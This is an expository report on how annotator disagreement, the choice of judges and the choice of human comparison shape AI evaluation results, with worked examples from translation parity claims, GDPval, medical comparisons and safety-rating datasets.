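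Bazaid and Zubiaga built their own dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

People can disagree even more when the rating scale is finer. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to script everyday conversations, such as a customer cancelling a subscription. AI models then proposed the next line. Five annotators rated how closely each proposal matched the writer's line in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable reply. All five gave the same rating about a quarter of the time, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.33.

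Disagreement among annotators affects AI scores because AI systems match human ratings best on items where the annotators agree. An AI judge giving yes-or-no verdicts had an agreement of 0.93 with the most common rating when all five annotators chose it, and 0.76 when only two did. A test with more disputed items will therefore make the same system look worse.

### Telling slips from differences of view

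The Arabic dataset also allows a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from carelessness. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and every annotator got at least 95% of theirs right. They also showed annotators 96 comments a second time, and on average the annotators changed their label on 6.6% of them.

Suppose the three annotators held identical views and each had a probability e of slipping on a given comment. One person labelling the comment twice would give two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), and three people would split with probability 3e(1 − e), which is 1.5 times as high. Given how often individual annotators contradicted themselves, slips alone would split the group on about 10% of the comments. The annotators actually split on 34%, so slips probably explain less than a third of the splits. The true share would be higher if annotators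 remembered some of their earlier answers, since that would make them look more consistent than they were.

Some of the remaining disagreement clearly comes from different standards. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%, so they must have disagreed on at least 22%. The hidden comments were all clear cases, so they can't show whose standard was better.

Few datasets include repeated items, so researchers often have to infer slips from the pattern of votes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied strong disagreement using only items on which at least two annotators opposed the majority. The Arabic annotators' figures imply a slip rate of about 3.4%. If five people with the same views slipped that often, exactly one would dissent on 15% of items, and two or more on only about 1%.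 Requiring two dissenters therefore removes most slips, but it also removes any genuine view that only one annotator holds.

### Near-perfect scores for the popular answer

Disagreement about opinions can make a system look superhuman even though its judgement is no better than anyone's. Suppose 60% of people favour one answer to each question, 40% favour the other, and no fact settles the matter. Suppose also that an AI system always gives the more popular answer. The table shows how it would score against answer keys from panels of different sizes, compared with a typical person who wasn't on the panel.

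| Annotators who vote on the key | AI system | Typical person | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| 3 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| 5 | 68% | 54% | 15 |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 38 |

The system and the people are the same in every row. A large panel nearly always picks the popular answer, so the system scores close to 100%, but a small panel often picks the unpopular one by chance. Two separate panels of three would disagree on 46% of these questions.

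The system can predict what most people would say, which is useful. But the people in this example gave their own opinions. If researchers had asked them to guess the majority's answer, many might have scored far above 60%. A fair comparison would give people and the system the same instruction.

### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that an AI system can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. Simple arithmetic shows that it can. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

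0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A system that is right 85% of the time agrees with one of these people on more questions than that:

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71%

A perfect system would agree with each person 80% of the time. A system that agrees with each person more than 68% of the time is therefore more accurate than any one of them, but it could still be less accurate than a group, since a majority vote of five would be right 94% of the time.

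A system can also exceed the supposed ceiling on matters of opinion. In the Arabic dataset, two annotators of the same comment agreed 77% of the time (all the unanimous comments plus a third of the split ones). A system that always gave the majority label would agree with an average annotator 89% of the time (all the unanimous comments plus two thirds of the split ones). It would be hard for a real system to reach 89%, because chance decided some of the two-to-one votes.

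*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested the idea with simulations. Two annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had a number x, and an annotator put it in the first class with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so they often disagreed about items with x near zero. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from those labels. Both annotators and the model then labelled 100 new items.

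Over 100 runs, the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.58 on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. The model's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.67. Cohen's kappa was 0.16 among the annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The model did better because it learned which class was more likely for each x and always chose it, while the annotators' choices were partly random.

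Richie and colleagues then tried 54 more settings. They gave the annotators different standards, made them more consistent, hid from the model some of the information the annotators used, and made the model's answers partly random. In 46 settings, the model agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators had. Differences in the annotators' standards increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

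These simulations are much simpler than real annotation, but real systems have passed the supposed ceiling too. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen that found 20 such systems in six papers, on tasks from labelling clinical notes to detecting deception. Agreement between people is still informative. In the first simulation, the model tended to score higher in runs where the annotators agreed more, with a correlation of 0.48.

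The mistaken belief can waste money as well as mislead readers. In 2015, Felix Hill and colleagues built a new dataset of word similarities partly because systems had already reached the level of human agreement on older ones. Richie and colleagues argue that researchers could have kept using the older data to improve their systems.

### Whether a model can replace an annotator

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues still held this belief in 2026. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, they asked people to complete three tasks with the help of chatbots and used GPT-5 to score the results. To check GPT-5, three people scored 54 results from each task. Morabito and colleagues called human agreement "the practical ceiling for an automated scorer" on such subjective work. Yet on one task, GPT-5's correlation with people was 0.575, higher than the 0.387 correlation between people.

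Those two figures are not directly comparable. The first compares GPT-5 with the average of three people, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. The second compares one person with one other person. If pairs of people correlate at r, a fourth person of the same kind should correlate with the average of the three at about

r / √((1 + 2r) / 3)

The last column of this table shows the formula's result for each task. These results are approximate because the formula is meant for a slightly different kind of correlation from the one Morabito and colleagues used.

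| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three people | A fourth person and the average of three (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Morabito and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, because agreement over the three tasks averaged 0.301 for GPT-5 with people and 0.298 for people with each other. A fourth person would probably have averaged about 0.41, so GPT-5 may be as good as another person at scoring pictures but worse at the other two tasks. All of these differences are uncertain because each task had only 54 results.

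A fair test of whether a model can replace a human annotator would leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test, a statistical procedure for justifying replacing human annotators with language models.

A model that can replace one annotator may still be a poor replacement for all of them, because it could predict the majority's label very well and give no sign that a third of people disagree. Ni and colleagues found that predicting the majority label and predicting how annotators split are separate abilities. They tested language models on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Asking a model directly what share of annotators would choose a label usually gave a closer estimate of the real split than asking it ten times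 for the most likely label and counting the answers. The second method was usually better at predicting the majority.

Training can also affect the two abilities differently. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 models, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On the items that divided people most, the R1 models came closer to the human split than the chat models did in only 9 of 50 comparisons. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the result may not hold for current ones.

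### Scoring against all the labels

Researchers can score a system against the whole distribution of labels, often called a soft label, instead of choosing a single answer. The contest that Leonardelli and colleagues ran did this with cross-entropy, for which lower scores are better. To calculate it, one multiplies the share of annotators who chose each possible label by the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave that label, adds up the results and reverses the sign.

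Suppose three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, and three systems give different probabilities that it is.

| Probability of "offensive" | Majority-vote key | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 1.85 |
| 60% | right | 0.67 |
| 45% | wrong | 0.72 |

Scored against the majority vote, the first system ties with the second and beats the third. Cross-entropy ranks it last by a wide margin, because it gave nearly all its probability to one label on a tweet that divided people. The lowest, and therefore best, possible cross-entropy on this tweet is 0.67, not zero, and that minimum rises with disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore warn against comparing cross-entropy scores from different datasets.

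About 30 teams took part in the contest. Their overall rankings were similar under the two kinds of scoring, but some teams' ranks differed greatly. On a set of Arabic tweets, the two teams that tied for the best score against the majority labels tied for 14th place on cross-entropy. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a similar result in EXIST 2023, a contest on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets. The team that ranked first against the majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th against the distributions.

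Soft scoring can penalise overconfidence too heavily. On one set of English tweets in Leonardelli and colleagues' contest, one team's system had a respectable F1 score of 80.9% against the majority labels but a cross-entropy of 0.729. Assuming the organisers used natural logarithms, a system that answered "50–50" to every tweet would have had a better cross-entropy, 0.693. Reporting both scores would keep such a useless system from looking good.

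Majority-vote keys are least reliable on the most disputed items. Leonardelli and colleagues found that labels from the 14 best systems were marked wrong 46% of the time on these items. Much of this error could come from the key. If 60% of the public favours one label and a panel of five splits three to two, the panel's majority will pick the less popular label 40% of the time. Even a system that always gave the public's preferred label would then be marked wrong on 40% of such items.

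A third approach scores a system against each annotator separately. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced a version called disagreement deconvolution in 2021. It compares a system's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion and can adjust any standard performance measure, according to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023). Scoring against individuals lowers the highest possible score wherever people disagree. A system that gave the majority label for every Arabic comment would score 100% against the usual key but 89% against the individual annotators.

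This approach also makes it easier to compare systems with people, because agreement with individual annotators can be measured for both. Cross-entropy can't sensibly score someone who just answers "yes" or "no", because it treats the answer as complete certainty and gives an infinite penalty if even one annotator disagrees. On the Arabic comments, a person would score 77% and an ideal system 89%, and the system's advantage would clearly come from predicting other people's labels.

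None of these scores shows what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with smaller models they had trained on their Arabic data. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 on a version of F1, and the better of the small models scored 0.77. But GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious advice on modesty and harmless comments about gender as sexist, while the small models tended to miss sexism that was only implied. A moderator choosing between them would care more about the kinds of mistakes they make than about the 0.03 difference in score.

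### Giving some annotators more weight

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how often each annotator confuses good answers with bad ones, then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that an answer is good. The AI system receives that probability as partial credit for the answer, whereas a majority vote would give it full credit or none.

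Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time call an answer correct, and a third who is right 95% of the time calls it incorrect. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the probability that this one is correct is

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

A majority vote would give the system full credit, and STABLEVAL would give it 0.11.

Bonagiri and colleagues tried STABLEVAL on four sets of real labels. One was MT-Bench, where 65 annotators had compared answers from six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6% of them. STABLEVAL left the chatbots in the same order but narrowed some of the gaps between them. GPT-4's lead over Vicuna, a small open model, fell from 0.313 to 0.225. When the researchers repeatedly left out some of the annotators, a chatbot's rank typically varied by 0.197 places with STABLEVAL and 0.259 with majority vote.

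The other datasets give less reason to switch from majority vote to STABLEVAL. Two of them compared only two systems each, and the order never changed under either method. The fourth had only 39 medical summaries and two annotators, and STABLEVAL's rankings varied more than majority vote's. Majority vote also did well in simulations, with a ranking accuracy of 98.8% even when 40% of the annotators were adversarial, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL.

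STABLEVAL assumes that every answer has one true level of quality. If a fifth of annotators consistently hold a different view, the method can wrongly classify them as unreliable and reduce their influence, as Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore handles differences in skill better than differences in values.

### When a fact settles the answer

A single answer key is the right choice when a fact decides the question. Suppose a biopsy confirms a tumour that 30% of radiologists missed on the scan. Scoring against the distribution of their labels would give the best result to a system that assigned the tumour a 70% probability, and would penalise one that assigned it 100%. A system should not learn to reproduce the radiologists' mistakes.

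Where such evidence exists, it is also better than a vote. If 60% of people share a misconception, adding annotators makes the answer key more likely to be wrong. A person who knows the truth then scores lower on that question than a system that repeats the misconception.

Sometimes an item has a correct answer but doesn't include enough information to determine it. Papenmeier and colleagues used sentences in which people described a laptop or jacket they wanted to buy. One was "I am going to buy a new cheap one". The writer had one of the two products in mind, but a reader could only guess which.

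People judge a system less harshly for mistakes on such sentences. In an experiment with 225 participants, Papenmeier and colleagues showed some of them predictions from one of three invented classifiers, each 73% accurate. The first made its mistakes on easy sentences, the second on difficult ones and the third on impossible ones. Participants thought the first was the least accurate and the third the most accurate.

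Researchers can check whether a lead depends on the disputed answers. In the earlier example of five people and one AI system, reversing the key on ten of 100 yes-or-no questions moved the margin by 20 points, the largest change that ten reversals can produce. A lead in percentage points is therefore safe if it is more than twice the percentage of questions in dispute. On the Arabic comments, where 34% of the labels are disputed, a lead would have to exceed 68 points, so any realistic claim to beat people at that task depends on whose judgement the key adopts.

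## When people judge AI work against human work

For work that has no answer key, such as a news translation or a sales forecast, evaluators ask judges to compare an AI system's version with a person's. In a blind pairwise comparison, each judge sees both versions without knowing which is the AI's, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Evaluators then report the AI's win rate, which is the share of comparisons it wins. Alternatively, judges rate each version separately, for example from 0 to 100, and evaluators report the difference between the mean ratings of the AI and human work.

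The result depends on who judges and whose work the AI's is compared with. Adding judges evens out their individual tastes but doesn't correct for a poor choice of human competitor. For example, a hundred judges can correctly agree that an AI system beat a careless translator, but their agreement doesn't show that the system would beat a careful one.

### Microsoft's parity claim

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news as well as professionals did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. The articles came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time, in random order, and rated English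 versions of it from 0 to 100.

| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Professional translation from scratch | 68.5 |
| Professional correction of Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The system statistically tied with the first human translation and significantly beat the other two. The best and worst human translations differed by 6.4 points, compared with half a point between the system and the best one. If the comparison had used only WMT's translation, the system would have led by 6.9 points. Hassan and colleagues knew that WMT's translation contained errors and had commissioned new translations.

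### Changing the texts, the judges and the context

Microsoft released its data, and two groups published re-evaluations that August. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally written in English. WMT's translators had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

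Toral and colleagues first reanalysed the crowd workers' ratings. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100, which was barely statistically significant. On sentences originally written in English, the lead disappeared. Removing the English-original half of the test was therefore enough to undo the parity result.

They also asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the translations of originally Chinese texts. On a scale calculated from all the pairwise preferences, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's system. The researchers put it 0.38 points ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers. Both values are low,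 and five judges are too few to separate the effect of professional training from individual taste.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested how context affects judgments of translations. They had professional translators, with almost 14 years' experience on average, choose between human and machine translations of single sentences and of whole articles. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese original, and others judged only which version was better English.

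| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Microsoft's crowd workers had rated the translations for accuracy. Professionals who rated accuracy one sentence at a time got the same result, with no significant preference between the human and machine translations. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation, because some errors are visible only in context. In one article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three names, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might look acceptable in its own sentence. Professionals also preferred the human translation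 for the quality of its English, even without context.

The accuracy result for single sentences is based on only two translators' ratings, because the researchers had to discard the other two translators' sentence ratings. Even so, using only original Chinese texts, choosing professional judges and showing whole articles each shifted the comparison in the human translator's favour.

### A second professional translation

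The two groups then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second human translation from a different firm, which edited it heavily to make the English read well. Professional translators again compared whole articles.

| Comparison | Accuracy | English |
|---|---|---|
| First human translation against the machine | 52% to 37% | 50% to 22% |
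| Second human translation against the machine | 50% to 41% | 61% to 18% |
| First human translation against the second | 64% to 27% | 34% to 44% |

On accuracy, the two professional translations were 37 points apart, more than twice the gap between the first one and the machine. The second translation's lead over the machine could have been due to chance. The second translation's editors had apparently cut content to make the text flow. In a sample of 150 sentences, 62 had lost some meaning in the second translation, compared with 22 in the first and 34 in the machine's.

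If Microsoft had bought its human translation from the second firm, even professional judges who read whole articles would not have refuted its claim about accuracy, though they would still have refuted a claim about the quality of the English.

### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger test on translations from WMT's 2020 contest. Professional translators marked every error they found, up to five per passage. A major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so a lower total is better. Other professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6, and so did crowd workers. These are the results for three human translations from English to German and for the system with the fewest penalty points:

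| Translation | Rank in WMT's own ratings | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1st | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4th | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 10th of 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best system | 3rd | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |

When the professionals marked errors, all three human translations took the top places, including the one that WMT's raters had placed last. The professionals' simple ratings gave the same top three, so the difference from WMT's ranking was probably due mainly to who judged rather than the more elaborate method. The professionals' average ratings also varied more across the ten translations, spanning 1.84 points compared with 0.46 for the crowd workers.

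The results for Chinese to English were similar. WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine, but the professionals put it ahead of every machine. The human translations would have had the fewest penalty points in both languages even if major errors had counted no more than minor ones.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

WMT has since adopted most of these reforms. Its 2025 evaluation, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), used professional annotators, whole documents and texts in their original language. The organisers chose many of the texts because they expected them to be difficult for machines to translate. Human translations still reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs for which they were available. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as or better than the human translation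 in ten.

| Language pair | Human translation (0–100) | Best system | Judges | Correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 5 | 0.69 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 8 | 0.53 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 40 | 0.28 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 39 | 0.23 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 6 | 0.36 |
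| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 1 | none |

The stricter methods that undermined Microsoft's claim in 2018 therefore support claims of parity, or better, for many languages in 2025. But the evidence is uneven. One person judged all the Czech-to-German translations, so it is unclear how much that result reflects one reader's taste. The human translators were professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues note that their work did not necessarily receive the editing that a published novel or a sworn translation would. WMT also did not test Chinese-to-English translation, the subject of the original dispute.

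*In the Blind* (2026) reports that year's human ranking of 38 systems over 16 language pairs, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came eighth. Automatic scoring compares each system's output to a reference translation, and the paper is about replacing human references with machine-made ones. On passages that also had a human translation, both kinds of reference reproduced the human judges' ranking of 30 systems about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. The machine-made references were therefore about as useful for ranking systems, but this doesn't show that they were equally good translations. GPT-5.5 had the highest automatic score against the machine-made references, 23% of which it had produced itself.

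### GDPval and the counting of ties

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise judging for a much wider range of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a slide presentation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For the 220 tasks in a public subset, other experts in the same occupation compared AI systems' work with a professional's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

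Each task has only one human deliverable. A few weak deliverables would barely affect the overall win rate across the subset's 220 tasks, but they could easily change the result for one occupation, such as nurses, because each occupation has only five tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, which suggests that the deliverables were better than typical professional work.

The judges were not completely blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The judges' taste also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so judges who cared less about layout might have ranked them differently. Telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and avoid wordiness, among other things, raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points.

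Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a win and the other a tie. Judges choosing at random between two evenly matched deliverables would agree about 50% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's, so it was probably below 71% for the best models.

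Random errors by judges make the weaker side look better than it is. Suppose one deliverable is always better, there are no ties, and each judge identifies the better one 82% of the time. Two judges would agree on about 71% of comparisons, and a model whose work was worse on every task would still win 18% of the time. When OpenAI asked additional experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings. Experts reviewing its wins would presumably have overturned some of those too.

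Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the 2025 paper, at 47.6%. That figure counts ties as wins, so the professionals won outright in the other 52.4% of comparisons. The table shows what the same score would mean for different shares of ties.

| Share of ties | Model's outright wins | Ties counted as half | Ties counted as wins | Score of an equally good rival, ties counted as wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
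| 0% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 42.6% | 47.6% | 55% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 37.6% | 47.6% | 60% |

When ties count as wins, a score of 50% indicates parity only if there are no ties. If 20% of comparisons are ties, two equally good professionals would each win 40% outright and score 60%. At the same tie rate, a model that scored 55% would seem better than the professionals, even though it had won 35% of comparisons and lost 45%.

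Later scores depend less on how ties are counted. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with professionals, who won the other 29.1%. The model won more often than it lost if ties made up less than 41.8% of comparisons.

### Physicians' replies on a forum

A comparison can also favour AI because the human work is weak. For a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 195 questions that people had posted on Reddit's medical forum AskDocs. Judges rated its replies and those of physicians on the forum. They rated 78% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'.

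Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, downloaded the replies and found that the physicians wrote 52 words on average and ChatGPT wrote 211. One physician answered a question about arm pain when sneezing with "The answer simply is no.." Another told someone worried about cancer to stop googling.

These physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, and nothing suggests that they wrote as they would to their own patients. The study therefore gives little evidence about physicians in general. It is better evidence for someone deciding whether to post on the forum or ask a chatbot, because it compares the answers they would get from each. Collins similarly argues that people often compare AI with an idealised physician when the real alternative is much worse.

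Length may explain part of the result. In the persuasion experiments, limiting the AI to roughly the length and speed of human messages removed its lead over coached debaters. A similar test could have asked physicians to write 200 words or limited ChatGPT to 50.

### Seventeen audiologists and four judges

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, September 2026) was fairer to the human side. It compared 17 practising audiologists with a system built on GPT-5. Both sides consulted the same simulated patients, played by another language model, in 30 Chinese and 28 English cases. Four other audiologists judged the transcripts without knowing which came from the AI. Two of them scored each consultation on a 21-item rubric covering history-taking, communication, diagnosis and treatment.

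On a five-point scale, the AI averaged 4.30 and the audiologists averaged 2.96. Each of the 58 cases had one human consultation, and the AI outscored it every time, so leaving out any one audiologist would not have changed the conclusion.

Every judge scored the AI higher on average, but the margin ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points. When the same judge scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs, lower in five and the same in three.

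### What leaving out a judge can detect

Li and colleagues used a leave-one-rater-out analysis to check whether one judge was responsible for the result. This repeats the calculation once for each judge, leaving out that judge's scores. Suppose four judges score an AI system's lead at +2.0, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 points. The average is +0.35, but without the first judge it is −0.2, so the lead depends entirely on that judge. In the audiology study, the AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points whichever judge Li and colleagues left out.

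The judge who favored the AI most scored only Chinese consultations. Without that judge, the AI's lead in Chinese fell from 1.75 points to about 1.3, much closer to its lead of 0.91 in English. That judge may have been unusually harsh on the human audiologists, or may have noticed faults that the others missed.

A bias that all the judges share is a different matter. Leaving aside random error, the measured lead has three parts:

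measured lead = true difference + shared bias + average of the judges' individual biases

Recalculating the result without one judge shows how much it depends on that judge, but doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives the AI an extra half point for sounding organised, that half point remains whichever judge is removed.

Microsoft's translation study shows that a result can be stable even when all the judges share a blind spot. Hassan and colleagues ran six rounds of judging, three on one set of sentences and three on new sets, and the system tied with a professional translation made from scratch every time. But every judge saw only isolated sentences, so leaving out any of the judges would not have revealed the inconsistent names that professionals could see in whole articles.

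The rubric is the most likely source of shared bias in the audiology study. Li and colleagues had used its 21 items to develop the AI's 19 rules of conduct on 73 training cases. Some of the rules correspond directly to items on which the judges scored the AI, such as checking that the patient has understood, so the AI was in effect prepared for this test. That preparation would have to add about 1.35 points on a five-point scale to explain the AI's whole lead. A new panel using a different rubric could show how much of the lead remains.

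One of the rules also discourages urgent referral for a new or sudden symptom if a specialist has already examined it, even when there are fresh warning signs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians would have to revise this rule before real use. The scores do not reflect this fault. Both judges failed the AI on appropriate escalation in only one consultation, compared with 17 for the human audiologists.

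## Safety tests: who rates harm, and which experts set the comparison

Developers use safety tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. In some tests, people judge whether a model's replies are harmful. Other tests compare the model's knowledge with that of experts in a hazardous field such as virology. In both kinds of test, choosing different people can change the decision.

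### How 104 people rated one chatbot

According to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, safety datasets usually have three to five ratings per item, which is often too few to compare two models reliably. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more for *DICES Dataset*. They asked 123 people in the United States to rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited roughly balanced numbers of raters from several age groups and races, then removed 19 for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

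Each person answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe", so someone who answered "yes" by mistake to a random 1% of the questions would rate about 15% of harmless conversations "unsafe". Of the ratings, 33% were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

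In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations only the experts saw a problem, and in 4% only the crowd did. Using the crowd's labels instead of the experts' would therefore lower the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points, with no change in the chatbot.

Crowd raters also disagreed with one another. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among the Black raters, 70% (16 of 23) called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters (9 of 25). Whether a majority vote counted the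 reply as a violation would therefore depend on which of these two groups rated it.

Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and its gap was not typical. Across all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect. Combinations of the two mattered more. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. These estimates are rough because the dataset had only 24 raters in the category that included East Asian women.

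### What raters believe

Race and gender are rough proxies for people's beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked raters about their beliefs directly in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts and filled in questionnaires on subjects such as free speech, tradition and race. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words.

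People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Raters' race was much more weakly correlated with their ratings, at about 0.1. Black raters rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White raters at 3.59. A developer could therefore balance a panel by race and still have one with skewed beliefs about race.

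Raters with more conservative or more racist views were more lenient towards anti-Black posts but tended to find the posts in African American English more offensive. A panel of such raters could therefore produce the same overall violation rate as another panel while objecting to different posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, and the results for anti-Black posts were in the same direction. Sap and colleagues also tested PerspectiveAPI, a popular automatic toxicity detector, and found that its scores on anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs.

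### Two models, two groups and two thresholds

Safety tests often report a violation rate, the share of a model's replies that count as harmful. Suppose two models each give 100 replies. Model 1 gives 80 harmless, 15 disputed and 5 clearly harmful replies. Model 2 gives 87 harmless, 3 disputed and 10 clearly harmful replies.

Every rater has a 2% chance of objecting to a harmless reply and a 95% chance of objecting to a clearly harmful one. For a disputed reply, the chance is 30% for people in group A and 70% for people in group B. Five people from one group rate every reply independently. The expected violation rates are:

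| Raters | A reply is a violation if | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | a majority objects | 7% | 10% |
| Group B | a majority objects | 18% | 13% |
| Group A | anyone objects | 25% | 21% |
| Group B | anyone objects | 28% | 21% |

Model 1's violation rate ranges from 7% to 28%, and it is rated safer than Model 2 only in the first row. Group B's majority ratings favor Model 2 even though it gives twice as many clearly harmful replies, because a violation rate counts a disputed joke and a dangerous instruction equally. Reporting severe violations separately would avoid this problem.

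The choice of group matters less when one objection is enough to flag a reply, because almost every disputed reply has at least one objector. But about 30% of the Model 1 replies that group A flagged would be harmless. The share of replies flagged also rises with the size of the panel, as the "solved by anyone" score does for puzzles. With 20 people from group A, 47% of Model 1's replies would be flagged.

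### Misunderstandings, vague rules and differing values

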